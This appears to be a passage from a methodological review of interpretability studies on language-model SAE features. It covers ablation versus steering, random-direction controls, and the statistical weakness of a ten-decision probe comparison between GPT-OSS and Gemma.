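| Translation | 27 features: 10.1 (1.3) | 14 features: 27.1 (1.8) | 16 features: 34.0 (2.5) |

Removing any of the chosen sets did more damage than removing its random counterparts, and for most sets it did several times as much. Small sets can therefore matter a great deal to a task. But Hoang and colleagues caution that the results don't show that every feature in a set is necessary. Removing the nine TopK features for the label task lowered performance by 81.6 points. One of them might account for nearly all of this drop, all nine might contribute, or some might compensate when others are removed. Restoring one feature at a time to the ablated model would help to tell these cases apart.

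The number of features a task seems to need also depends on the dictionary. For invented rules, removing 78 ReLU features did about a third as much damage as removing 20 Matryoshka features in the same model and on the same task. The sets left out features that fire only for particular words, so little damage doesn't mean the task depends on few features in that dictionary. To show that a set is sufficient, a team would have to keep it and remove everything else, as circuit researchers do when they measure faithfulness.

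### Steering past the redundancy

For this reason, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used steering instead of ablation in *Many Are My Names*, their study of how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant character and the personas that users ask it to play. In a preliminary check, ablating one feature rarely changed a behaviour they knew was tied to it. They suggest that other features carried the same information, or that the model recovered it from another token. They chose steering because adding a signal can bring out a behaviour no matter how many other features carry the same signal.

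Steering can show that a feature is able to produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. Strong steering along almost any direction also changes the output. For a feature to pass, Danilov and colleagues required a consistent effect on at least 10 of 12 answers in at least two of six groups of tests. Of 50 random directions per layer, 72% met this standard in the early layer, 60% in the middle one and 40% in the late one, so a count of features that passed would have meant little.

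Real features and random directions differed more in the kind of effect they had. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had no clear effect across the groups, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. Fifteen real features made other characters behave like the assistant, and none of the random directions did.

### What ten cases can support

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, compared how widely two models spread information about needing an external tool, such as a market-data search, across their SAE features. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict this need from the features, then set the probe's most important features to zero and counted how often its decision flipped. Removing 10 features flipped 4 of 10 decisions for GPT-OSS 20B, while removing 200 flipped 1 of 10 for Gemma 3 27B. They conclude that the signal is more concentrated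 in GPT-OSS.

Ten decisions per model are too few to support this comparison. The 95% interval for the flip rate runs from 12 to 74% for GPT-OSS and from 0.3 to 45% for Gemma. If both sets of features had the same true flip rate, a difference at least this large would arise about 30% of the time. Distinguishing a true rate of 40% from one of 10% with 80% power would take about 32 decisions per model. Removing 50 or 100 features from Gemma's probe flipped no decisions, but zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 25%.

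The average change in the probe's predicted probability uses more of the data than the flips do. It was 0.43 for the 10 GPT-OSS features and 0.15 for the 200 Gemma features, which points towards a more concentrated signal in GPT-OSS. However, differences between the two probes could also produce this gap. The GPT-OSS probe used 200 features and a lasso penalty, which tends to put the weight on a few of them, while the Gemma probe used 2,000 features and an elastic net penalty, which tends to share weight among correlated features.

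Tatsat and Shater also removed the features only from the probe's input, which they say tests the probe and not the model. They leave to future work whether either model would have made different tool calls without those features.
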